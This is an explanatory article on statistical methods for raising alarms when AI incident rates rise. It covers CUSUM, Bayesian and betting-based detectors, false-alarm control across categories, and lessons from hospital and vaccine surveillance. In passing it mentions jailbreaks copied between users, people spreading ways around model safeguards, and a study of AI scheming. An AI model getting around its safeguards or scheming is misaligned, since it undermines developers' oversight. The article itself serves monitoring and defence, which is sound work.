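In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for raising an alarm while observations are still coming in. It requires a baseline rate and a target rate, which is the higher rate the team most wants to detect. In the example, the baseline is one incident per 15 days and the target is one per 5 days.

At a constant rate λ, an interval of *x* days has probability density λe^(−λ*x*). Dividing the density at the target rate by the density at the baseline shows how much better the target explains the interval:

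(1/5)e^(−*x*/5) ÷ (1/15)e^(−*x*/15) = 3e^(−0.133*x*)

The logarithm of this ratio is the amount that the interval adds to the score:

1.099 − 0.133*x*

An interval shorter than 8.2 days raises the score and a longer one lowers it. The most that any interval can add is 1.099.

If the team knew when a change might have happened, it could add up these amounts from that date. It doesn't, so it wants the largest total over all possible starting points. Page's method finds this with one addition per incident. Whenever the running total falls below zero, the earlier intervals are evidence against a change, and the best starting point must lie in the future. The team therefore resets the score to zero:

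new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 1.099 − 0.133*x*)

This method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It amounts to a likelihood-ratio scan with both rates fixed in advance. In the example log, each of the first six intervals lowers the total, so the score is still zero on day 88.

| Day of incident | Interval (days) | Amount added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 16 | −1.03 | 0 |
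| 93 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 97 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 103 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 106 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.99 |
| 112 | 6 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| 116 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.86 |

With an alarm threshold of 2, the method nearly raises an alarm on day 106 and raises one on day 112. With a threshold of 4, it raises none by day 120. These results make the method look better than it usually would, because the target is close to the rate that the log actually reaches, and a team choosing a target in advance would seldom get that close.

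### Quiet days as evidence

The score in the table changes only when an incident happens, but the days between incidents are also evidence about the failure rate. If the system stopped failing after day 116, a score updated only at incidents would stay at 2.86 forever.

The chance of no incident for *t* days is e^(−*t*/5) at the target rate and e^(−*t*/15) at the baseline. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.133*t*, so each day without an incident lowers the score by 0.133. By day 120, after four such days, the score has fallen to 2.33. If no more incidents occurred, it would reach zero on day 138.

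The two calculations agree. During an interval of *x* days, the score falls by 0.133*x*, and the incident at the end adds 1.099. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which describes a CUSUM that runs in continuous time, notes that its score can rise only at the moment of a failure. A team therefore never has to raise an alarm on a day without an incident. It does need to know that no incidents went unreported. If the reporting form was down for a week, the score would fall by 0.93 even if incidents had occurred.

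### Choosing a threshold

The threshold affects both how often false alarms occur and how long a real change goes undetected. The *average run length* is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For CUSUM on intervals, each observation is one incident. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of incidents, between a real change and the alarm.

For a threshold *h*, the average run length is at least e^*h*. The proof is short:

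1. Write L for the likelihood ratio of an interval, here 3e^(−0.133*x*). If nothing has changed, L averages exactly 1, because weighting the ratio by the baseline density gives back the target density, which adds up to 1.
2. Define a second score, R, which starts at zero. After each interval, add 1 to R and multiply the result by L. Since L averages 1, R grows by an average of 1 per interval.
3. When the alarm comes, the average value of R therefore equals the average number of intervals so far.
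4. R is also the sum, over every possible starting point, of the product of all the ratios since then. CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest of these products. At the alarm that product is at least e^*h*, so R is too.

A threshold of 2 therefore guarantees an average of at least 7 incidents between false alarms, and a threshold of 4 guarantees at least about 55, which would take about 2.3 years to occur at the baseline rate.

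The guarantee is cautious because it ignores the amount by which the score overshoots the threshold and every starting point except the best. For exponential intervals, the average run length can be calculated exactly, and it is more than four times as long as the guaranteed one. The same calculation gives the average delay before an alarm after the rate triples, if the score is zero when the rate changes.

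| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Exact average run length | Average detection delay | Alarm in the example log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 incidents | 30 incidents (1.2 years) | 4.9 incidents (24 days) | Day 112 |
| 2.55 | 13 incidents | 55 incidents (2.3 years) | 6.1 incidents (30 days) | Day 116 |
| 4 | 55 incidents | 253 incidents (10 years) | 9.4 incidents (47 days) | None by day 120 |

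A team that wants 55 incidents between false alarms could therefore use a threshold of 2.55 instead of 4, and in the example log it would get its alarm on day 116. But the exact figures hold only if the intervals are exponential and the baseline is right. If the true baseline is one incident per 12 days and the team believes it is one per 15, the exact average run length at a threshold of 4 falls from 253 incidents to about 90. Errors of this size are easy to make, because a year of records at the baseline rate contains about 24 incidents, and chance would often move that number by five.

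An average run length can also be falsely reassuring, because times to a false alarm vary about as much, relative to their average, as the intervals between incidents do. With an average of 55 incidents, or 2.3 years, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is still roughly one in three.

### How delay depends on the size of the change

The delay depends on how much each incident adds to the score, on average, once the rate has risen. If the intervals now average five days, each incident adds an average of 1.099 − 0.133 × 5 = 0.43. Statisticians call this average the information per observation, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. The score takes about 4/0.43, or 9.3, incidents to reach a threshold of 4, which is close to the exact figure of 9.4.

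In general, if the rate rises by a factor ρ and the team has chosen the right target, the information per incident is

ln ρ − 1 + 1/ρ

If the rate doubles, the CUSUM score rises by an average of 0.19 per incident, so it takes about 21 incidents to reach a threshold of 4, or roughly five months at the doubled rate. If the rate rises tenfold, the average is 1.4 per incident, and the score reaches the threshold after about three incidents, or four to five days. A modest rise in a rare kind of failure may therefore go undetected for months.

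The threshold affects delay much less than it affects false alarms. Raising it by 1 multiplies the guaranteed run length by 2.7 but adds only about 2.3 incidents to the delay after the rate triples. If false alarms are a serious problem, it's usually worth accepting a slightly slower response to have fewer of them.

### What the optimality theorems assume

No rule can do better than CUSUM by a measure Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. The measure is a rule's worst case, which is the longest average delay across every possible change date and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the score at zero, so the delays in the table above are its worst cases. Lorden showed that as the required average run length γ grows, the shortest worst-case delay any rule can achieve approaches ln γ divided by the information per observation, and that CUSUM achieves it.

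In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on this measure for any average run length, not just long ones, according to *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018). This means that no rule with as few false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

The theorem requires independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes that better information about when a change can occur might allow a method to outperform CUSUM. AI developers often have this information because they know when they released each version. A team could reasonably lower its threshold for a few weeks after a release, provided it decides this in advance and counts the extra false alarms.

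The other assumptions are harder to meet. Incidents that trigger one another aren't independent, and nobody knows the new rate in advance. A CUSUM with a target of one incident per five days responds poorly to smaller rises. If incidents came every ten days on average, 50% more often than normal, a ten-day gap would lower the score by 0.23. The alarm would sound eventually, but only after a chance run of short gaps.

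### When the new rate is unknown

One remedy is to estimate the new rate from the data. For each possible starting point, the team takes the *k* intervals since then, with a total length of *s* days, and uses *k*/*s* as the raised rate. With a known baseline λ₀, the score for a rise becomes

*k* ln(*k*/(λ₀*s*)) − *k* + λ₀*s*

and the team takes the highest value over all starting points. This is the *generalised likelihood ratio*. On day 116, the last six intervals total 28 days and score 2.87, almost the same as CUSUM's 2.86, because the estimated interval of 4.7 days is so close to the target of five. If incidents had been arriving every ten days or every day, the estimate would have adapted, and the fixed target would not.

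This flexibility makes the generalised version sensitive to very short gaps. Two incidents 0.1 days apart score 4.0 on their own, because the estimated rate is ten a day, whereas CUSUM would add at most 1.1. If two people report the same failure on the same morning and nobody merges the entries, a team using the generalised version could get an alarm from a single event. The team can avoid this by capping the estimated rate or by requiring a minimum number of intervals.

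The bound of e^*h* no longer holds either, because the method searches over rates as well as dates. A team has to find the average run length by simulation and choose a higher threshold.

The baseline may also be unknown, as with a new product. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) covers this case for exponential data. After each observation, the method repeats the retrospective scan, estimating one rate before each possible split and another after it. It raises an alarm when the highest score exceeds a threshold chosen to give the desired average run length. Like the Laplace test, it does not detect a system that has failed too often since its first day.

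### Bayesian alarms

A team may prefer to estimate the probability that the rate has already changed. Albert Shiryaev developed a rule for this in the early 1960s. It assumes that the rates before and after the change are known, and requires a prior probability of a change at each step. After each interval, the team uses the same likelihood ratio as CUSUM to update the probability that the rate has changed, and raises an alarm when that probability passes a set level.

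With a prior of 2% per interval, meaning one change in 50 incidents on average, the probability that the example system has changed is 1% on day 88. It then rises to 5%, 12%, 17%, 32%, 40% and 56% on day 116. These probabilities are easier to explain to a manager than a score of 2.86, but they depend on the prior. If the team had expected one change in 200 incidents, the probability on day 116 would be 22%.

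As the prior probability of a change shrinks towards zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the *Shiryaev-Roberts* rule, which doesn't need a prior. Its score is the quantity R from the proof above, which adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the best one. In the example log, R is 22 on day 106, 31 on day 112 and 56 on day 116. A threshold of 55 guarantees an average of at least 55 incidents between false alarms, and with it the rule gives the alarm on day 116. CUSUM needs a threshold of 4 for the same guarantee, and gives no alarm by day 120. Most of that difference arises because CUSUM's guarantee is loose. If both thresholds are set so that the average run length is exactly 55, the two rules give the alarm on the same day.

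The better rule depends on how one measures delay. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compares CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts on exponential data. CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's measure of worst-case delay, and Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal for a measure that averages the delay over all possible change dates. Shiryaev proved, for a continuous signal with random noise, that the Shiryaev-Roberts rule is best when a change comes only after a long time and many false alarms, with a restart after each. Incident monitoring fits these conditions quite well. Still, the choice between the rules probably has a small effect compared with a wrong baseline.

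### Estimating how long the current rate has lasted

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, dropped the assumption that the rates are known. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. (This has nothing to do with the average run length of an alarm.) It keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all with each new observation:

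1. For each possible run length, predict the new observation using only the data since that change.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by how well it predicted what happened.
3. Split each result in two. One part goes to the possibility that the run continues and is now one step longer. The other goes to the possibility that the rate has just changed and the run length is back to zero.
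4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The split in step 3 depends on how often the analyst expects changes. The method also needs a prior for the rates, since a new run starts with no data. It can detect any number of increases and decreases, so it would also detect a return to normal after a fix. The computation per observation grows with the length of the log, but Adams and MacKay suggest discarding very unlikely run lengths to keep it roughly constant.

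Evidence of a change is considerably weaker when the rates are unknown. The last six intervals of the example log are 17 times as likely under a rate of one incident per five days as under the baseline. If the new rate is unknown and has a broad prior centred on the baseline, the ratio falls to 2.9. If the analyst must also learn the old rate from the first six intervals, starting from the same prior, the ratio falls to 1.6. With changes expected once in 50 incidents, a ratio of 1.6 would hardly justify an alarm, so teams with good records of past incidents should build them into the prior.

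Adams and MacKay tried their method on weekly counts of the coal-mining disasters, expecting a change about once in 1,000 weeks. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) later ran a similar analysis on yearly counts and found the live estimates very unstable, with the most probable run length jumping from year to year. The estimates became stable only when the method could wait for later data before judging each year, as it did with a lag of 15 years. With a lag of 25 or 30 years, they settled on a change that the paper links to the 1887 Act, but a mine inspector could not have waited that long.

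## False alarms when many kinds of failure are watched at once

A developer may want to watch each kind of failure separately, because a rise in leaked passwords could go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of wrong medical advice. Suppose a team sorts its incidents into 200 categories, each with a baseline of one incident per 15 days, and runs a separate CUSUM score on each. It sets the thresholds so that each category averages at least 55 incidents, or about 2.3 years, between false alarms. Across 200 categories, that allows up to about 88 false alarms a year. If four categories escalate and the team catches all four, 4 of its 92 alarms are real, or about 4%. The chance that 20 alarms in a row are all false is then about 40%, so staff would soon have good reason to ignore them.

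The figure of 88 assumes that the true average run length is no longer than the guaranteed one. With a CUSUM threshold of 4, the true average is about ten years, so there would be 19 false alarms a year and 17% of alarms would be real. Both figures assume that the team has the right baseline for every category and resets a score to zero after each alarm. The categories don't have to be independent, because average counts add up either way, but related categories would tend to produce false alarms together.

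The example also depends on a large log that records nearly 4,900 incidents a year. With a tenth as many incidents, there would be only about nine false alarms a year, but detecting a tripled rate would take about ten months instead of one.

### Why repeating a 5% test every day fails

Testing too often can cause false alarms even in a single category. If a team ran a 5% test every day on that day's data alone, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass 50% after two weeks.

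Daily tests on a growing log share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data has a 19% chance of giving at least one false alarm if it is run at ten equally spaced points as the data accumulate, and a 37% chance if it is run at a hundred.

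If the team never stops testing, a false alarm is certain. Once the log is 100 times as long as it was at an earlier test, the data from that test make up only 1% of it. The new test score then has a correlation of just 0.1 with the old one, so the team is running a nearly independent test with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The same thing happens each time the log grows another 100-fold.

### Tests that allow for repeated looks

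A sequential test uses a higher cutoff, set so that all the looks together have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Vaccine safety monitoring often uses the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes it, the analyst first computes a critical value from the planned number of looks and the amount of data expected at each. At every look, the analyst estimates how far the risk has risen and compares the log-likelihood ratio with that value. Detecting a real rise takes longer this way, because each look requires stronger evidence than a single test would.

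MaxSPRT counts from the start of monitoring, so it suits a vaccine that may have been harmful from the first dose better than an AI system that gets worse later. By day 116 the example log has 12 incidents against 7.7 expected. The score is only 1.0 because the 88 normal days dilute the recent rise. Even a single one-sided 5% test would require about 1.35, so there is no alarm.

Sequential tests also assume that data already tested will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Incident logs often break this assumption, because people file reports late and reviewers reclassify old ones.

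A *confidence sequence* gives a range of plausible failure rates each time the team looks at the data. If the rate is constant, there is a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain it, however long the team keeps looking. The team can raise an alarm once the whole range lies above the baseline, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. These ranges are wider than ordinary 95% intervals. For normally distributed data, one common version is at least one and a half times as wide, so it needs more than twice as much data for the same precision.

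### Betting against the baseline

A newer family of methods is easiest to understand as gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that incidents are now coming faster than the baseline. After each interval of *x* days between incidents, the gambler's money is multiplied by 3e^(−0.133*x*), the likelihood ratio used in CUSUM. A 3-day interval doubles the money, and a 16-day interval cuts it to about a third. If the rate is still at the baseline, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.

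In a fair game without borrowing, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A team can therefore check the gambler's money every day and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate had tripled on day 0, the alarm would have come after seven or eight incidents on average. But in the example log, the gambler has lost nearly everything by day 88 and has 10 cents on day 116.

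*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this problem by starting a new bet at every observation. In the example, a new gambler joins with $1 before each interval, and the team's total is the sum of everyone's money. By day 116, twelve gamblers have put in $12 and hold $56 in total, $17 of which belongs to the one who joined after the incident on day 88.

With the multiplier above, the gamblers' total is the Shiryaev-Roberts score, and a threshold of 55 guarantees an average of at least 55 incidents between false alarms. The same guarantee holds for any *e-detector*. This is a score that, if nothing has changed, has an average value no greater than the average number of observations made by the time the team stops, whenever that is.

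The bets no longer have to come from a known distribution, but they must be fair or unfavourable under every distribution that the team counts as normal. Suppose the share of sessions that users flag should average no more than 2% a day. The team could multiply each gambler's money by 1 + 10 × (share − 0.02), which gives 1.3 on a day when users flag 5% of sessions and 0.8 on a day when they flag none. The guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the expected share on each day, given what came before, is at most 2%.

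Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They treated an average points difference of −1 or worse as normal, and assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80. With a threshold that guaranteed at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the method raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

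This generality usually slows detection somewhat, because a bet that is safe under many distributions grows more slowly than one designed for the right distribution. A stricter version limits the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm by making the gamblers' starting stakes add up to $1. Later gamblers then start with very little, and Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the date of the change. If the *j*th gambler starts with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) dollars, a tripling of the rate after 100 incidents could take about 21 more incidents, or three and a half months, to detect. For a system that will run for years, a guaranteed average run length is probably the better choice.

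All of these methods need a description of normal behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends them to cases where the distribution before the change is also unknown.

### Controlling the share of false alarms across categories

A team watching many categories may care most about what share of its alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged categories in which nothing has changed. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's standard method for controlling it ranks the categories by strength of evidence and requires less evidence to flag each one when many have strong evidence.

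Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this method has a problem when applied to continuous monitoring. Any detector with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the team reports at the first alarm, everything in its report is false. A longer average run length delays the report but leaves the false share at 100%.

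They therefore let the permitted false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. The team runs an e-detector for each of K categories and flags the *r* categories with the highest scores, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*th highest score is at least K/(α*r*). If monitoring lasts at most H observations, setting α to *q*/H keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q* no matter when the team chooses to report.

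Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed data, each with 400 observations. When nothing changed, separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams gave at least one false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for the new rule. When the averages of ten streams each rose by half a standard deviation, the separate detectors took 61 observations to flag eight of the ten, and the new rule took 85. The gap was smaller when 50 streams changed, with 68 observations for the separate detectors and 77 for the new rule.

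They also tested an older rule by Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau that holds the false discovery rate to 5% on any date chosen in advance. When nothing changed, it still gave a false alarm in 91% of runs, because the date of the first alarm is not chosen in advance.

The delay would be longer for the team with 200 categories. If the team updated a Shiryaev-Roberts score for each category every day, a threshold of 825 would guarantee an average of at least 825 days, or 2.3 years, between false alarms in any one category. Holding the false discovery rate to 10% at any report within a year requires a threshold of 730,000 if only one category has escalated. With a tripled failure rate, that category's score would take about 79 days longer to reach 730,000 than to reach 825. If four categories escalated together, the threshold would be a quarter as high and the alarm would come about 16 days sooner.

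The 10% limit may be stricter than a team needs. If nothing changes, it means at most a 10% chance of any false alarm all year, and most teams could handle several. Thresholds that rise over time are another option, but Halme and Koivunen (2026) warn in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that such thresholds can make detection very slow when a change comes late.

### Doctors and hospitals

Researchers have tried such methods on real medical records, including those from two scandals whose facts were later established. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998.

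In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a sequential test to both sets of records, adjusting for how likely each patient was to die anyway. For Bristol's operations on children under one year old from 1984 to 1995, the test could have given an alarm once the national register of heart operations for 1991 came out. For Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, it could have given one in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and which doctors he was compared with. His murders ended in 1998. The test gave no alarm for a team of heart surgeons in London, included for comparison.

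That study looked at units already under suspicion and one comparison group, so it gives little evidence of how many innocent doctors a national system would flag. *Following Shipman* (2003), by Paul Aylin and colleagues, tests CUSUM charts on a whole population of doctors, using deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. With a threshold designed to detect 97% of doctors whose patients' death rate rose by two standard deviations, the charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. If the other 32 were innocent, 3% of the alarms were real, close to the 4% in the invented example.

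A stricter threshold, set for a rise of four standard deviations, still flagged 11 doctors besides Shipman. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of them. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care, though in 39 cases the notes had too little detail for them to judge the death certificate. The most likely explanation for the high death rates was that more than a third of these doctors' patient deaths occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The investigators called their work time-consuming and costly. No correction for multiple testing would have prevented these alarms, because the death rates really were high.

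England's hospital regulator later ran this kind of monitoring on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could run about 200,000 CUSUMs, one for each of 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital organisations. It combined small groups and produced about 30 alerts a quarter. At first the designers recalculated the threshold from the data to keep the false discovery rate below 10%. The threshold was usually near a p-value of 0.001, so they later fixed it there, partly because a changing threshold was hard to justify to the public.

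The regulator checked each alert for recording errors before contacting the hospital, and pursued only 42 of the 85 alerts it received between August 2007 and July 2008. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led to an improvement plan. The search for another Shipman had a far lower yield, partly because murder is rarer than the ordinary problems the regulator was looking for.

An early alarm helps little if the response is slow. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust triggered alerts for several kinds of patient from mid-2007, and repeatedly blamed them on how it coded its records. The regulator began investigating only in March 2008, and found sustained excess deaths.

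### Vaccines and outbreaks

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors health records for side effects, chose sequential tests so that it could check its data every week. In a trial run on whooping cough vaccines, the older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The sequential test had no protection against a strong rise in recorded seizures over time, which, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, was most likely due to improved data collection.

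*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a study that tested MaxSPRT on drugs whose effects were already known, using six years of records on about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as harmless controls. Two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

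The error rate in practice is hard to establish. Two thirds of the 18 vaccine monitoring studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reported no further evaluation of the signals they found. MaxSPRT corrects for repeated looks at one outcome, but not for testing several outcomes. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of American children, tested 15 outcomes every month. If 15 independent outcomes each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%.

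Public health agencies face the problem on an even larger scale. Since the early 1990s, England and Wales have screened weekly infectious disease reports with an algorithm designed by the statistician Paddy Farrington. It predicts each week's count from the same season in earlier years and flags counts that are too far above the prediction. With 2,000 diseases, even a 0.5% false alarm rate would mean ten false alarms a week.

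The original algorithm gave too many false alarms because its baseline was too low. It was designed to give past outbreaks less weight in the baseline, but it also gave less weight to many ordinary high weeks. In 2013, Angela Noufaily and colleagues published a revision that gives less weight only to clearly exceptional weeks and uses more of the past data.

In real records, nobody knows for certain which alarms are false. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues therefore built test data from 20 years of reports on more than 2,000 diseases (*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, 2016). They separated the outbreaks from the background, shifted one of the two by 12 months and recombined them, so they knew where every outbreak was.

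The revised algorithm seldom gives false alarms, but it missed most outbreaks in the simulations in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*. The most sensitive methods produced enough false alarms to overwhelm investigators, and no method was good enough for a large surveillance system. Alarms also tend to come late. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, an average of 46% of an outbreak's cases had occurred before the Farrington algorithm detected it, compared with 41% for the fastest method.

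### Setting a threshold from costs

A team has to decide how much delay it will accept to avoid a wasted investigation. Shiryaev's approach, as Halme and Koivunen describe it, minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a weight times the average delay. The weight is how bad a day of delay is compared with a false alarm.

For the team with 200 categories and four real escalations a year, each a tripling of the rate, the options look like this:

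| CUSUM threshold | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Delay per escalation | Total delay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 162 | 2% | 24 days | 96 days |
| 2.55 | 88 | 4% | 30 days | 120 days |
| 4 | 19 | 17% | 47 days | 188 days |
| 5 | 7 | 36% | 59 days | 236 days |

Raising the threshold from 2.55 to 4 avoids 69 wasted investigations but adds 68 days of undetected escalation, so it is worthwhile if an undetected day does less harm than about one wasted investigation. Raising it from 4 to 5 avoids only 12 more and adds another 48 days, so it is worthwhile only if an undetected day does less than about a quarter of the harm of a wasted investigation.

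The harm from delay may also accelerate, for example if users are spreading a way around a model's safeguards. Vincent Poor found that when this harm grows by a fixed percentage with each observation, the best rule is a CUSUM with a small constant added at every step. If the harm grows by 10% per incident, the constant is 0.095. In the example, any interval shorter than 9 days would then raise the score, compared with 8.2 days without the constant.

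For rare, severe harms, nobody knows how bad an undetected day is compared with an investigation, but every threshold implies some estimate. A team that chooses a threshold of 4 over 5 is acting as if an undetected day is at least a quarter as bad as an investigation, and its managers can ask whether they believe that. A tenfold error in this ratio moves the best threshold by 2.3, which changes the delay by only about 27 days but changes the number of false alarms tenfold.

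The team can also reduce the work each false alarm causes. England's hospital regulator dropped half its alerts after an internal check, before any hospital had to respond. An AI developer could likewise check first for duplicate reports and changes in how staff log incidents, then fully investigate only the alarms that remain.

For the most severe failures, it can be better to investigate every incident than to wait for enough incidents to estimate a rate. In this example, that would cut the delay to five days per escalation but cause nearly 4,900 wasted investigations a year, so it is the best policy only if an undetected day is at least as bad as roughly 600 wasted investigations. Severe failures are usually rarer, so there are fewer incidents to investigate and a pattern takes longer to appear. If incidents in every category were a tenth as frequent, the threshold would fall from 600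 wasted investigations to about six.

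## Clusters of incidents without a lasting change in rate

An alarm can correctly detect a cluster of incidents even though the system is no worse than before. In the example log, the last six intervals all lasted six days or less. A lasting rise in the failure rate would explain that, but so would chance. One cause could also have produced several entries, for example because several customers reported the same failure. Or incidents could have triggered further incidents, as when someone posts a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and other people copy it.

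The right response to a cluster depends on its cause. A cluster that arose by chance needs no fix, duplicate entries need merging, a jailbreak needs blocking, and a faulty release needs repair.

### Chance runs

At the baseline rate, the chance that the six intervals after a given incident all last six days or less is about 0.0013. Such a run could start at any of the year's 24 or so incidents, so the chance of one in a single stream of incidents is roughly 3% a year, and we would expect about six runs a year across 200 streams. These figures count a run of seven short intervals twice, because it contains two runs of six. Counting each unbroken run once lowers them to about 2% and four a year.

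The team with 200 categories expected four real escalations a year. Even if every one lasted long enough to produce a run like this, about half of the runs the team saw would be due to chance.

The incidents that follow a cluster are better evidence of a lasting change in rate than the cluster itself, which the team noticed only because it was unusual. The team would see four or more incidents in the next 30 days 14% of the time if the rate had not changed, and 85% of the time if it had tripled. Four is therefore a reasonable cutoff, as long as the team sets it before the 30 days begin.

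### One cause with many entries

If each failure leads to exactly four reports, the average monthly count of reports is four times the average count of failures, but the variance is 16 times as large. If the failure count is Poisson, its variance equals its mean, so the variance of the report count is four times its mean. Statisticians call a variance above the mean *overdispersion*.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public records of incidents involving deepfakes and self-driving cars. They found that the variance of the report-based counts was 12 to 14 times the mean. The car data contained 565 media reports of 75 incidents. When they counted each car incident once, in the month it happened, the variance was 1.2 times the mean, and a Poisson model fitted almost as well as one that allows for overdispersion. Most of the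 clustering in the car reports therefore came from repeated coverage.

Merging related entries can reduce these clusters, but it can also hide harm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on X, counts unique incidents instead of posts. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU financial rules require firms to group IT incidents with the same root cause. However, one public database of cyberattacks lists 30 attacks that resulted from a single flaw in log4j, a widely used piece of software. A team that recorded them as one incident would badly understate the harm, because the attacks had many victims. It is safer to keep every entry, label its cause, and count both causes and harmful events.

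### Alarms for overdispersed counts

Overdispersion makes Poisson-based alarms go off too often. Suppose a team flags any category with six or more incidents in 30 days, six being the number in the last 30 days of the example log. If each category averages two incidents per 30 days, a Poisson count reaches six 1.7% of the time, which means about three false flags a month across 200 categories. With the same average but a variance of six, the chance rises to 8.8%, or about 18 false flags a month.

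The second figure assumes a *negative binomial* distribution, the usual replacement for the Poisson. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) describes it as a Poisson model in which the rate itself varies. If the expected count varies around an average of *m* with a variance of φ*m*², then the variance of the actual count is

*m* + φ*m*²

The first term is ordinary Poisson scatter, and the second comes from the varying rate. In the example, φ is 1. As φ approaches zero, the model becomes Poisson.

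With the negative binomial, the team would need to raise its cutoff from six incidents to ten to get back to a false alarm rate of 1.7%. But if the average in one category tripled to six, the higher cutoff would reduce the chance of flagging the increase in a given month from 40% to 21%.

Disease surveillance faces the same trade-off. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, an Australian study, found that a negative binomial CUSUM gave fewer false alarms than the standard alternatives for a given sensitivity, but was worse at early detection. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, a test on hospital infections, the negative binomial CUSUM detected five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while the other five methods each detected all seven. Seven outbreaks are too few to rank the methods, but one would expect the negative binomial CUSUM to miss more.

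If the past data used to estimate φ include real escalations that nobody noticed, those escalations increase φ and make similar ones harder to detect. A high φ also doesn't show why the counts vary, since duplicate reports and incidents that trigger one another could both increase it.

### Incidents that trigger further incidents

In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. In a *Hawkes process*, the failure rate at time *t* is

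rate(*t*) = μ + Σ (*n*/*w*) e^(−(*t* − T)/*w*)

where the sum runs over all earlier incident dates T. The constant μ is the background rate, at which incidents occur without any trigger. Each incident adds *n*/*w* to the rate, and the addition then fades over a typical time of *w* days, the *memory time*. Suppose the background is one incident per 15 days, *n* is 0.5 and *w* is seven days. An incident then raises the rate by 0.071 a day, slightly more than doubling it, and about 37% of that rise remains a week later.

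The number *n* is the *branching ratio*, the average number of incidents that one incident triggers directly. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), a review, explains the process as a family tree. Background incidents are "immigrants", and each can have offspring, which can have offspring of their own. With a ratio of 0.5, an immigrant has on average half a child, a quarter of a grandchild, and so on:

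1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

So the average rate is twice the background rate, and incidents arrive every 7.5 days on average instead of every 15, although the background rate has not changed. If *n* stays at 0.5, clusters make the rate rise and fall around that average, but there is no escalation.

Triggering also causes overdispersion. According to *Hawkes Processes* (2015), over a long period the count has a mean of μ*t*/(1 − *n*) and a variance of μ*t*/(1 − *n*)³. At a branching ratio *n* of 0.5, the variance is four times the mean, the same as when each failure produces four reports. An analyst who knew only that the variance of Abraham and colleagues' report counts was 12 times the mean could mistake repeated news coverage for triggering with a branching ratio of about 0.7.

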